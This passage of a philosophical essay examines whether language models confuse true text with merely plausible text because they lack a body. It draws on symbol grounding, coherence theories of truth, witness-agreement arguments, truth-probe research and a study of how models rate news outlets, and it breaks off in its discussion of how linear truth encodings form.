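# Does the lack of a body explain why language models confuse true text with plausible text?

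## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Large language models are computer programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. Their writing is fluent, but some of it is false. A common argument attributes these errors to the models' lack of a body, senses, and any contact with the world except through text. The argument joins two claims. The separation claim is that nothing inside such a model distinguishes an accurate account from a merely coherent one. The explanation claim is that the lack of a body is the reason. People tend to assert both together, but the separation claim could be true even if the explanation claim is false.

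Take two short biographies of a Victorian churchman.

> William Stubbs was Bishop of Oxford. He wore the gaiters that went with the office, and he died in his bed in 1901, at the age of seventy-five.

> William Stubbs was Bishop of Oxford. He wore the gaiters that went with the office, and he died in a railway accident in 1896, aged seventy.

Bishop Stubbs did die in bed, as The Philosophers' Magazine reports in discussing an example Bertrand Russell based on him. The railway accident is invented. Both texts are grammatical and suit the period, and the dates and ages agree with each other. A reader who had never heard of Stubbs could not tell which was true. What in a program that predicts text could treat the two texts differently?

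### How a text predictor works

The program cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how the model then uses the tokens so far to estimate a probability for every possible next token, and how training changes those estimates. The training procedure compares each estimate with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters (the stored numbers that fix how it computes) to make that token more probable in that context. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log P(next token | tokens so far) over all the training text.

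Suppose both biographies were in that text. Training on the accurate one raises the probability of "his" after "he died in", and training on the invented one raises the probability of "a". Both changes follow the same formula, whose inputs do not include how Stubbs died.

While a trained model processes a passage, each layer computes a new vector for every token. These temporary vectors are called activations. They change with the passage, while the parameters stay fixed after training. In practice, asking whether something "inside" the model differs between the two biographies means asking whether the activations differ.

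Training a model only to predict text produces a base model. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on examples of good answers and reward the outputs that human raters prefer. A pure language model is one trained only to predict text, with no images, sensors, tools or live access to the world. Many assistants now in use accept images and run searches, so the argument applies most directly to base models.

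### Plausible, coherent, true

A statement is plausible, as the term is used here, if it is a likely continuation given the text a model learned from. Plausible statements are often true. For example, the most likely word after "The capital of France is" is "Paris". But a plausible statement can be false when people often write things that are wrong. *Language Without Propositions* (2026), a preprint on why models produce falsehoods, cites evidence that the myth that humans use ten per cent of their brains appears in text far more often than the correct statement.

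A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, test only for support. For a person in situation h with a question to ask, they define P_human(h) as the propositions that an idealised person could draw from reliable written content, and P_AI(h) as the propositions that a reader would draw from the model's answer. The answer is sound if P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), and anything in it that falls outside P_human(h) is a hallucination. A correct guess that falls outside P_human(h) is therefore still a hallucination. If a model is asked for the main inputs of photosynthesis and answers "light and carbon dioxide", the answer is sound even though it leaves out water. If the model adds soil, that part is a hallucination.

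Statements are coherent when they fit and support one another, whether or not they are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, consistency alone is too weak a standard, because two statements can each be consistent with a set and still contradict each other. For example, Stubbs could have died in bed or on the railway and still have been Bishop of Oxford, but he couldn't have died in both places. Philosophers have therefore proposed stronger relations, such as entailment or mutual explanatory support.

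Some of them went further and held that truth consists in coherence. Russell objected in 1907 that a false story can cohere as well as a true one. In the encyclopedia's version of his objection, "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with one set of propositions and "Jane Austen died in her bed" with another, and coherence gives no ground for preferring either set. In *Truth and Falsehood*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell wrote that a novelist with enough imagination might invent a past for the world that fits everything we know but differs from the real one. He still allowed that coherence is often an important test of truth once we know some truths, but denied that it is the meaning of truth.

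Defenders of the coherence theory reply that truth is coherence with what people actually believe, and nobody believes the set of statements in which Austen hangs. A roughly similar point applies to language models. The railway accident fits every other sentence of its own paragraph, but it may conflict with obituaries and reference works elsewhere in the training text. Agreement across many separate sources is harder to fake than coherence within a paragraph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates this with witnesses in court, whose agreeing testimonies can support a verdict that no single one could. How much a model uses such agreement is an empirical question.

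Russell's chapter also explains what makes a belief true. Someone who believes that Charles I died on the scaffold believes truly, Russell wrote, because of a historical event and not because of any quality one could find by examining the belief. This doesn't settle the separation claim, because a model's activations could correlate with truth without being what makes a statement true, and inspecting them could then help reveal whether it is true. Similarly, the height of the mercury in a thermometer rises and falls with a room's temperature but doesn't make the room warm.

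### Tracking the world

Robert Nozick gave this relation its best-known definition in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Becker and Black set out his two conditions for a person S and a proposition p in *The resilience of sensitivity*. "Variation", which philosophers now call sensitivity, requires that if p were false, S would not believe p. "Adherence" requires that if p were true, S would believe it. A belief tracks the truth if it meets both conditions.

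The same idea applies to texts as well as beliefs. An account tracks the world if it would have been different had the facts been different. If Stubbs had died at sea, newspapers and registers would have recorded it, and a biographer who worked from them would have written a different sentence, but the railway biography would read exactly as it does now. A sentence can also be true without tracking the world. Someone who guesses "1901" and happens to be right would have written the same sentence had Stubbs lived another year. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that if your belief is true by accident, there is a very similar situation in which you hold it and it is false.

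Sensitivity has been much criticized as a theory of knowledge, partly because it seems to imply that a person can know one thing, know that a second follows from it, and still not be able to know the second. Critics such as Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard prefer a condition called safety, which requires that whenever S believes p in a situation close to the actual one, p is true. A definition of tracking for texts doesn't have to serve as a theory of knowledge, so most of this dispute can be set aside. But Sherrilyn Roush has argued that sensitivity does not work for truths of logic, since there is no possible situation in which they are false, and this limit also applies to texts, so the definition suits dates of death better than theorems.

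The definition also leaves open how the facts come to shape the account. They could do so through eyesight, testimony or an archive, and the definition does not mention a body.

### Kinds of grounding

The claim involves the body through the idea of "grounding", a term for whatever connects words to things. The concern goes back to Stevan Harnad's 1990 symbol grounding problem, the puzzle of how symbols could mean anything to a system that can explain them only with more symbols. Writers since then have used the term in several ways, three of which matter here.

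Sensorimotor grounding links a word to perception and movement. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of "football", which a person connects with kicking, the look of a pitch and the sound of a ball. Referential grounding is whatever makes a word refer to a thing in the world, as "Paris" refers to the city. Social grounding comes from taking part in a community whose members are accountable for what they assert. In an example from Floridi and colleagues, Alice writes that snow is white, and others can ask her to justify it.

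The claim concerns embodied (sensorimotor) grounding, which is a link between words and things that comes from perceiving and acting with a body. Much of the philosophical literature is about reference instead, so its results have limited bearing on the claim. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's internal states to refer to things. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) locates a possible source of reference in the traces that human practice has left in the relations between words. If these accounts are right, the false sentence "Stubbs died in a railway accident" still refers to Stubbs, just as the true one does; otherwise it could not be false about him. *Language Without Propositions* also notes that a model could combine properly grounded terms into a false statement. Proving that models can refer without bodies would therefore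 not refute the claim, and proving that they cannot refer would not explain why they get one date right and another wrong.

### Four readings of "no mechanism"

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, state a strong form of the separation claim when they write that "there is no internal symmetry break between truthful and false continuations", because the model draws both from the same probability distribution. On their account, the model distinguishes only likely continuations from unlikely ones. Denying that a model separates true continuations from false ones can mean at least four things.

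| Reading | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nobody built a part of the model to check truth | Such a part in the model's specification |
| Objective | No term in the training objective rewards truth | Such a term in the formula |
| Signal | No learned internal state differs between true and false statements | A state that reliably differs |
| Control | Such a state exists but does not govern what the model writes | Evidence that the state steers the output towards the truth |

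The design and objective readings are true of a base model by construction, because its layers are general-purpose and its training formula contains only tokens and probabilities. They fit a post-trained model somewhat less well, because raters who mark down false answers reward truth, or at least what they take to be true. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in *Language Without Propositions*, adds that predicting the next word very well may require mostly true beliefs about the world. If so, even plain text prediction would indirectly favour truth, although the formula has no term for it.

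Neither of these readings implies the signal reading, although writers often treat them as if they did. Language models translate even though nobody builds a translation unit into them or puts a term for translation into their objective. The argument from a shared distribution doesn't establish the signal reading either, because the activations that lead up to a probability could differ between a true and a false sentence even where the final probabilities are close.

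*Language Without Propositions* defends the signal reading on conceptual grounds. It argues that truth belongs to whole propositions and that current models represent tokens, so they contain nothing that could be true. This is a claim about what the activations contain, and researchers can measure activations. The current dispute is over the signal and control readings.

### How researchers look for a truth signal

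A truth signal is any internal state of a model that differs between true and false statements. To find one, researchers run a model on many statements they already know to be true or false and record the activations for each. They then train a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from those activations. The simplest kind takes the activation vector **h**, computes **w**·**h** + b, and labels the statement true if the result is above zero. If the probe also works on statements outside its training set, the vector **w** marks a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. Several groups have reported such directions but disagree about what the directions represent.

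The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A value near 0 means the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly but with the labels reversed.

A high score would refute the signal reading as worded in the table. It would not show that the signal tracks what is true of the world, because the probe may have picked up something that usually accompanies truth, such as how often people write a sentence. Popular myths help to distinguish truth from frequency because they are false but often repeated. Implanted facts also help. These are false claims that researchers make a model accept by training it further on documents that assume them. For example, researchers could write a few thousand articles that mention Stubbs's railway accident in passing,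 train the model on them, and see whether the signal changes to match the new text.

Assessing the control reading requires evidence about output. A common measure is calibration, the match between the confidence a model expresses and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. That would suggest that some information about accuracy reaches the output, though a model could be well calibrated on short questions and still write a false biography when asked for one.

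### What the explanation claim requires

*Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a paper on neuroscience and AI, makes a mild version of the explanation claim. It argues that language models learn only from text and that the resulting lack of grounding "can lead to errors or hallucinations". Few people have reason to object to this, since a missing body can contribute to errors alongside other causes.

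The stronger version of the claim is that the lack of a body is the cause of the confusion, which implies two predictions. First, a model given a body, with the rest of its training unchanged, should get better at separating true accounts from coherent false ones. Second, a model without a body should keep confusing them even if developers change the text it learns from, the way they score its answers or its access to reference works. If those other changes do fix the problem, the lack of a body was at most one cause among several.

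The claim is difficult to test because a body brings several things at once. Ma and Narayanan (2026) try to separate them in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and grounding as a consistent, causal tie between symbols and a reality outside them. They argue that a program with no body could have grounding by acting in a digital environment and receiving feedback. They write about intelligence rather than accuracy, but the distinction applies here. If a model stops inventing railway accidents once it has a search tool, the improvement comes from access to records, which doesn't require a body.

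The comparison with people has a similar problem. Quattrociocchi and colleagues list seven differences between human and machine judgement, and grounding is only one of them. The others include memory of lived experience, causal reasoning and the ability to notice one's own uncertainty. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) objects that their analysis considers humans together with their whole biological, social and institutional environment but reduces the machine to its text generator, so much of the contrast is already built into the premises. The objection is fair, and it applies most strongly to the explanation claim, because a comparison in which so many things differ at once cannot isolate the effect of having a body.

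Floridi and colleagues propose a formal model with an arrow for direct experience of the world on the human side but not on the machine's side. They regard this difference as fundamental, but their test for hallucination doesn't use the arrow, so it doesn't depend on whether the machine has a body. The test compares the language model's answer with what a person could learn from reliable written content, which is also how anyone today would have to find out how Stubbs died.

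## The view that text without a body cannot separate truth from plausibility

The argument that language models confuse truth with plausibility because they lack a body grew out of a puzzle about dictionaries. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find each unknown word defined by other unknown words. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) describes how looking those up eventually leads back to the first word, with the learner still not knowing what any of them mean. Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990.

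Harnad set out the problem using the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room (1980). A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of characters and a book of rules for answering one string of characters with another. To someone outside, the replies seem like fluent conversation. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) recounts Harnad's view that the conversation has meaning only because the reader outside already knows Chinese, which makes that meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

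*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, locates the way out of the loop in the ability to learn some words by picking out what they refer to through perception and movement. In his 1990 account, this ability depends on two kinds of nonverbal representation: inner analogues of how objects look, sound and feel, and detectors for the features that all members of a category share. His example was that someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". Harnad therefore required only a base of directly learned words, and text could supply the rest.

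Coelho Mollo and Millière note that Harnad aimed the symbol grounding problem at symbolic AI, whose programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and that he hoped to solve it by joining such a program to a neural network. Today's language models are neural networks, but a pure language model has no base of the kind he described. In a dialogue with the chatbot Claude in *On LLM "Hallucination" vs "Confabulation"*, Harnad (2025) contrasts "grounded mortal users" with the model's "ungrounded, disembodied, superhuman verbal capacities". He thinks "confabulation" is a better name for the models' errors than "hallucination". He also sees a difference from human confabulation, because people feel discomfort when they run into a contradiction and he thinks Claude feels nothing.

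Harnad's problem concerns meaning, but proponents usually connect it to the claim about truth through what it takes to check a sentence. To check "there is a bear on the beach", you have to know what would count as a bear on the beach, and then look. A system trained only on text, they argue, can do neither. It can compare the sentence with other sentences, but that only tests coherence.

### The octopus on the cable

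Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the argument its best-known illustration in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see either island, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns. After a long time, it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends.

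One day the octopus cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well because small talk is repetitive. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how it worked for B. The octopus can't build anything and doesn't know what a coconut is, but a compliment might still pass as B's answer, since B used to reply to good news that way. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks urgently how to make a weapon. The octopus can't work out a helpful answer because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

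Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on form has no way to learn this relation.

The story is persuasive about advice but less so about truth. The octopus can't tell whether there really is a bear, but neither can B, who is on another island. B's experience of bears and sticks would help him suggest a weapon, but not catch A in a lie. At most he could reason that bears are rare on small islands, which is a judgement of plausibility.

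The octopus also reads the messages of only two people, and only one of them has seen A's beach. A language model learns from millions of writers, many of whom describe the same events independently. A chatbot can give usable advice about bears because so many people have written about them. Bender and Koller could reply that the model only has a larger stock of patterns, and they may be right that this isn't understanding. But the size and variety of that stock could still be decisive for accuracy.

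### Generation as a random walk

Quattrociocchi and colleagues apply the argument to current models by describing how these models produce text. A model gives each possible next token w a probability P(w | c), where the context c is the tokens so far. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats. Quattrociocchi and colleagues picture this as a random walk on a graph, where the tokens are the points, the learned probabilities are the weights on the links between them, and an answer is the route of one walk.

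A user can make a model's output more or less varied, for instance by having the program always take the most likely token. On this account, no such setting adds a constraint related to truth. The output tends to stay close to the phrases and ways of framing a subject that are most common in human writing. Readers mistake the resulting stability for belief, and they mistake the point where the text stops for a conclusion.

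Proponents of this view draw two conclusions. First, a false answer is not a malfunction, because models normally produce text with no tie to reality. Their answers match the facts only when the probabilities happen to favor true text or when something outside the model constrains the output. Second, larger models have the same problem, because scale improves the estimate of what people would write next but gives the model no information about whether that text is true.

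Quattrociocchi and colleagues grant that human judgement is slow and biased, but they argue that continual feedback from the world, other people and institutions corrects it. Someone who believes a gate is unlocked finds out whether they are right when they try to open it. A pure language model gets no such feedback while it writes, and its errors have no consequences for it.

In one of their examples, a model given only a transcript may read "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark, though anyone in the room would hear the threat. In another, tokenisation can split "therapist" into "the" and "rapist". They also argue that a person who doesn't know something can decline to judge, while a model has to produce some output. If it writes "I'm not sure", they treat that as another likely phrase, not as a report of its confidence.

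The transcript example compares a person who hears the voice with a model that has only the words, so the two differ in more than having a body. A fairer test would give both the same transcript. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite more relevant evidence that models are usually worse than people at recognising sarcasm and emotional tone in text. Their point about "I'm not sure" implies that a model's expressed doubt should be unrelated to its errors, which experiments can check.

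### Does one distribution mean no difference?

The claim that text without a body cannot separate truth from plausibility rests mainly on the "no internal symmetry break" argument from the first section. It is true that a language model has a single distribution over true and false continuations, as the argument's premise states, but the conclusion doesn't follow from this.

If an urn holds ninety red balls and ten blue ones, every draw comes from the same urn, but red is nine times as likely as blue. Similarly, a model might continue "Bishop Stubbs died in" with "his bed" at a probability of 0.9 and "a railway accident" at 0.01. Both continuations come from one distribution, which strongly favours the true one. The two would be symmetric only if swapping them left the probabilities unchanged, and nothing about the sampling procedure shows that it would.

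The distribution can give a popular myth a higher probability than the truth. A description of how the program draws tokens therefore can't show how closely likelihood matches truth. That is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by topic.

The random walk description also fits sources whose text tracks the facts. Any source that produces text word by word has a probability for each next word given the words before it, whatever goes on inside the source. An archivist might dictate only what she has checked against the parish register. An observer could work out how likely each word is at each point in her dictation and describe every sentence as a walk on the resulting graph, but her sentences would still track the facts. If the description fits her as well as it fits the model, it can't show that the model's text fails to track the facts.

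In *Beyond Epistemia*, the main published reply, Federico Cabitza and Gianluca Colombo make a more technical objection. They call the walk metaphor "insufficiently discriminating" because a model has no fixed table of transitions between isolated tokens. Each probability depends on the whole context and on what many layers compute from it. The formula P(w | c) is consistent with this, since c is the entire passage so far. The process is strictly a walk only if each point of the graph is a whole passage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible passages of just ten tokens, and no training text could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. The model therefore has to calculate probabilities for passages that were not in its training text. The dispute is about whether this calculation involves anything related to truth, and the graph leaves the calculation out.

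The phrase about probabilities that "happen" to line up with the facts has a further problem. If obituary writers reported that Stubbs died in bed because he did, and the model learned from them, then the match between its probabilities and his death has a cause. Calling the match a coincidence assumes what the argument is meant to prove. The argument still supports a weaker but important point, which is that nothing in the procedure guarantees that the more likely continuation is the true one, and a pure language model can't check by observing the world.

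### Coherence without a check

In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reach a similar conclusion by drawing on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. He held that people understand things through their involvement with them, within a life that has a past, a future, moods and concerns. Ackermann and Emanuilov call language models "coherence engines". In a model's "flat" space of relations between words, Aristotle and Galileo lie close together because both appear in writing about the heavens. If someone asks how Galileo's lessons on celestial motion influenced Aristotle's philosophy, a model may describe such an influence at length, although Aristotle died almost nineteen centuries before Galileo was born.

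They concede that current leading models are less likely to fall for this question, and that a model that does fall for it will often give both men's dates correctly when asked directly. They regard the improvements as filters over an unchanged defect. But a model that can supply the dates has the information that would expose the story and fails to use it, which fits the control reading better than the signal reading. The filter theory is also hard to test, because its supporters can attribute any error to the defect and any correct answer to a filter hiding it.

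If these models put coherence first, their false answers should be at least as coherent as their true ones. In *Confabulation* (2024), Peiqi Sui and colleagues analysed popular hallucination benchmarks, which are collections of model outputs labelled for accuracy. They found that the hallucinated outputs scored higher than the accurate ones on semantic coherence and on narrativity, which is roughly the degree to which a text reads like a story.

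This result partly supports the separation claim, because it suggests that a reader who relies on smoothness will tend to choose the wrong text. But it also counts against the claim. If false outputs are on average more story-like, a program that measured only story-likeness could sort false from true better than chance, using text alone. This would work even though the relation runs in an unexpected direction. Sui and colleagues measured only finished texts, so their result doesn't show that any model has or uses such a signal. Researchers also produced some of the benchmark hallucinations by instructing a model to write a false answer, and part of the difference may come from those instructions.

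### How models rate the news

Quattrociocchi's own group has also tested the idea that models substitute plausibility for judgement. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (PNAS, 2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues asked six models to label news outlets as reliable or unreliable. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Each received the text of an outlet's homepage but no definition of reliability. The researchers compared the labels with those of NewsGuard, a company whose experts rate news sites on criteria such as accuracy, corrections and ownership. The comparison covered 2,286 outlets, of which NewsGuard rated 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

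The models matched NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones, where GPT-4o mini rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%, substantially more than the others. These figures imply that every model agreed with NewsGuard on at least about 75% of all the outlets, while answering "reliable" every time would have scored 52%. The models rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues attribute this to associations in the training text, such as the frequent appearance of extremist rhetoric alongside misinformation.

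In a second test, the models saw only each outlet's web address. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of relevant outlets it finds. Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77. Loru and colleagues take this to suggest that the models may be recalling associations with an outlet's name rather than evaluating its content.

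That interpretation is reasonable, and it weakens any claim that the models were judging the pages. But the models may still have been sensitive to reliability. A reader who trusts a newspaper because of its record also relies on associations with a name, and the models' associations agreed fairly well with expert ratings. The task, however, was to grade sources, which is quite different from distinguishing true sentences from false ones.

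In the last part of the study, fifty non-expert volunteers in Rome assessed Italian-language outlets. They ranked five criteria, read the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. A system of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same fixed steps. On the 27 outlets that both groups assessed, the agents rejected every outlet that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but also many that it considered reliable. The volunteers showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard and judged outlets reliable about equally often whether NewsGuard considered them reliable or unreliable.

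Both groups usually ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured transparency about ownership, which professional fact-checkers also look for, while the volunteers gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. So on this task the participants with bodies relied more on style. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covered only 27 outlets and NewsGuard's experts have bodies too. But having a body can't explain the experts' advantage over the volunteers. The most obvious explanations are the experts' training, their explicit criteria and the time they spend checking.

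Results like these are a smaller problem for Quattrociocchi and colleagues than one might expect, because their thesis about "epistemia" concerns justification. They coined the term for a condition in which plausibility replaces evaluation and people feel that they know something without having judged it. They hold that this condition persists even when a model's answers are accurate, so evidence of accuracy can't refute the thesis. But evidence can refute their claim that nothing in the model distinguishes true continuations from false ones.

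### A formal version of the missing contact

Floridi and colleagues use a diagram of routes from a question to a set of propositions instead of the random walk. On the human route, a person consults written content and interprets it. On the machine route, the person writes a prompt, the trained model produces an output, and the person interprets that output. Only the human side has an experience arrow, which links a person's state of uncertainty to the possible worlds compatible with it. For someone unsure about the colour of snow, those might be a world in which snow is white and one in which it is grey. Looking at some snow would presumably rule out one of them.

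Under the inclusion rule from the first section, an answer is sound if it stays within what reliable written content supports. Ambiguous questions make the rule stricter. Suppose two people type "When did Stubbs die?", one thinking of the bishop and the other of George Stubbs, the painter of horses, who died in 1806. The model receives the same words from both. If it answers "1901", the answer is sound for the first person and a hallucination for the second. Floridi and colleagues show that an answer safe for both may contain only what the benchmarks for the two situations have in common. The model could resolve the ambiguity by asking "Which Stubbs?", but not by seeing and touching things.

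Under this rule, an answer can also be sound and false. If every reliable reference work had misprinted the bishop's date, a model that repeated the misprint would pass. The standard is therefore agreement with the best human record, so it doesn't need the experience arrow. Floridi and colleagues do not include lack of experience in their list of where the machine's route can go wrong, which covers cutting text into tokens, building the dataset, generalising from it, handling ambiguous prompts, sampling at random and interpreting the output.

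The arrow matters to their account of knowledge. They prove that an output counts as knowledge if the human and machine routes both lead to the same single world and the experience of the person who asked identifies that world as the actual one.

They conclude from this that language models circumvent the grounding problem. The models have no contact of their own with the world, but they draw on text by people who did, so their apparent competence derives from human experience. This is close to Harnad's point about parasitic meaning, but it has a different consequence for accuracy, because such text, like the books in a library, may preserve much of what those people found out.

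### The published replies

In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo agree that a language model has no lived world and bears no responsibility for what it writes, and they accept the warning about plausible text replacing judgement. Besides the mismatched comparison described in the first section, they object to the assumption that a claim is justified within a single mind. People reason from correlations, misread situations and are overconfident. Science is still reliable because records, replication, hostile review and a division of labour catch the errors. Telescopes and databases contribute to knowledge when people use them within these practices, even though telescopes don't perceive and databases don't remember.

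The disagreement has practical consequences. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think search tools and external databases only partly reduce the problem and can make it worse by giving the output more authority. Cabitza and Colombo respond with an example of two clinicians who use the same model. One uses the model on its own, while the other uses a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, separates them from the model's summary, shows conflicts between sources, and requires the clinician to check and countersign each assertion before it enters a patient's record. The model may be almost identical in both cases, but a false statement is much more likely to be caught in the second.

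This reply weakens the explanation claim more than it weakens the separation claim. Cabitza and Colombo say little about whether a model's activations differ between true and false statements, and they could accept that there is no difference. But if documents and a countersignature can restore the missing check, then the model's lack of a body doesn't explain why the check was missing.

In *Understanding Is Not in the Text*, a reply to Quattrociocchi, Celi (2026) agrees that language models produce fluent text without access to the world but questions the premise that knowledge requires direct bodily contact with reality. Much of what people know reaches them through inference and through language that other people have vetted. For Celi, the real novelty is that language models separate producing meaningful sentences from any commitment to their truth.

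A historian of Rome is a good test of this view. Everything she knows about Caesar's death comes from surviving texts and objects. Harnad could answer that she has seen people and knives and knows what it is for someone to die, so experience gives her words meaning even when her facts come from documents. That would explain how she understands the sentence "Caesar was killed in 44 BC", but not how she knows the year is correct.

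## The view that text alone carries enough information to separate them

Historians can trust the year of Caesar's death because several surviving sources support it and did not all copy one another. People who think text alone is enough apply the same reasoning to language models. Much of a model's training text comes from people who saw events or spoke to someone who had, and where many of these writers agree independently, their agreement is evidence about what happened. Detecting this agreement helps a model predict the text better, so training should push the model towards using it.

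This argument works only if the text contains enough information and training on prediction extracts it. A calculation with witnesses helps show when the text is informative.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose a bishop died in one of ten years, all equally likely, and witnesses try to recall which. Each witness names the right year with probability 0.4 and each of the nine wrong years with probability 0.6/9, or about 0.067. A witness is therefore six times as likely to say "1901" if the bishop died in 1901 as if he died in another year. Before anyone speaks, the odds on 1901 are 1 to 9. Each independent witness who says "1901" multiplies those odds by six.

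| Independent reports of 1901 | Odds on 1901 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| 2 | 36 to 9 | 80% |
| 3 | 216 to 9 | 96% |

Each of these witnesses is wrong more often than right, but three who agree are almost certainly correct, because there are nine ways to be wrong and mistaken witnesses rarely choose the same one. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis made this argument in 1946. He described a false witness's story as "one out of so very large a number of equally possible choices" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

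The figures depend on how witnesses go wrong. If the second and third only repeat what the first told them, the probability stays at 40%. Likewise, a thousand web pages that copy one encyclopedia article count as one witness. If each witness is right only one time in ten, which is chance, the multiplier is 1 and the probability stays at 10% however many agree. If a popular error leads every mistaken witness to the same wrong year, agreement lowers the probability that they are right, from 40% for one witness to 31% for two (0.16 against 0.36) and 23% for three.

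Philosophers have disagreed about whether agreement between witnesses can establish a claim when no witness is credible individually. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that it could, as long as the witnesses were independent, because truth-telling would be the only explanation for their agreement. Lewis had held that each witness must be at least slightly credible. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right, given the usual definition of independence, on which one report doesn't affect the probability of another once we know whether the claim is true. Let A be the claim, and E₁ and E₂ two reports of it. If a report on its own leaves the probability of A unchanged, that report must be equally likely whether A is true or false. The probability of getting both reports is then also the same in either case, so P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A). Poston (2021) writes in *Coherence & Confirmation* that the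 usual lesson of such proofs is that each report must support the claim individually before their agreement can add anything. Michael Huemer, who published an earlier proof, now prefers a different definition of independence that is compatible with BonJour's view.

Even among independent and fairly credible witnesses, the more coherent account isn't always the more probable one. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed this in 2003 using two sets of three statements. Which set is more likely to be true depends on how reliable the witnesses are. A measure that calculates coherence only from the content of the statements ranks the sets the same way however reliable the witnesses are, so its ranking must be wrong at some level of reliability. Olsson reached a similar result with a different argument. These proofs show that greater coherence doesn't guarantee greater probability, but coherence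 can still be a useful rule of thumb. In computer simulations by Angere, also reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all the established measures usually rated the more probable set as more coherent.

A reader of many texts therefore has to estimate how reliable the writers are and whether they copied from one another. The texts contain some evidence about both. For instance, copied passages share wording, and a careless writer will often contradict several careful ones.

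### What training does with contradictory text

A pure language model isn't explicitly trained to weigh sources against each other, but researchers can test whether prediction alone makes it favour correct answers. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability.

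In one version of the data, the errors were random. The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability when compared with every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. Smaller models trained on this data did not favor the correct solution. In the other version, the errors all followed one false rule for each type of problem. Here even the largest model gave the correct solution only 48.8%, and 49.3% when the true and false solutions had the same length. Larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, similarly gave the correct solution 54 to 57% against random errors and about 50% against a consistent false rule.

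The comparison with witnesses is imperfect, because each problem had one correct and one incorrect solution, so the model couldn't just choose the more common answer. Support for the correct solution had to come from other problems that follow the same mathematics. But as with witnesses, scattered errors give one another little support, while repeated instances of a consistent error support one another as well as true statements do. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions instead of half, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs, for example by replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mixture of original and altered paragraphs favoured the originals in only 46 to 49% of comparisons, no better than chance.

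These results come from one author's preprint on small models. He first proposed that models favour correct answers because they are easier to compress, but withdrew that explanation after his control experiments failed to support it. In one further test, where a false rule corrupted only the first multiplication, models slightly favoured the correct answer, and he has not established the reason for this exception. The evidence therefore supports a modest form of the view, in which training on prediction can favour truth over scattered errors but usually not over errors that follow a consistent rule.

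### How a truth signal could form

Krestnikov measured the probabilities that models gave to answers but did not examine their activations. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) asked why a truth direction would form inside a model. They start from what they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. A passage that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore predict the second one better.

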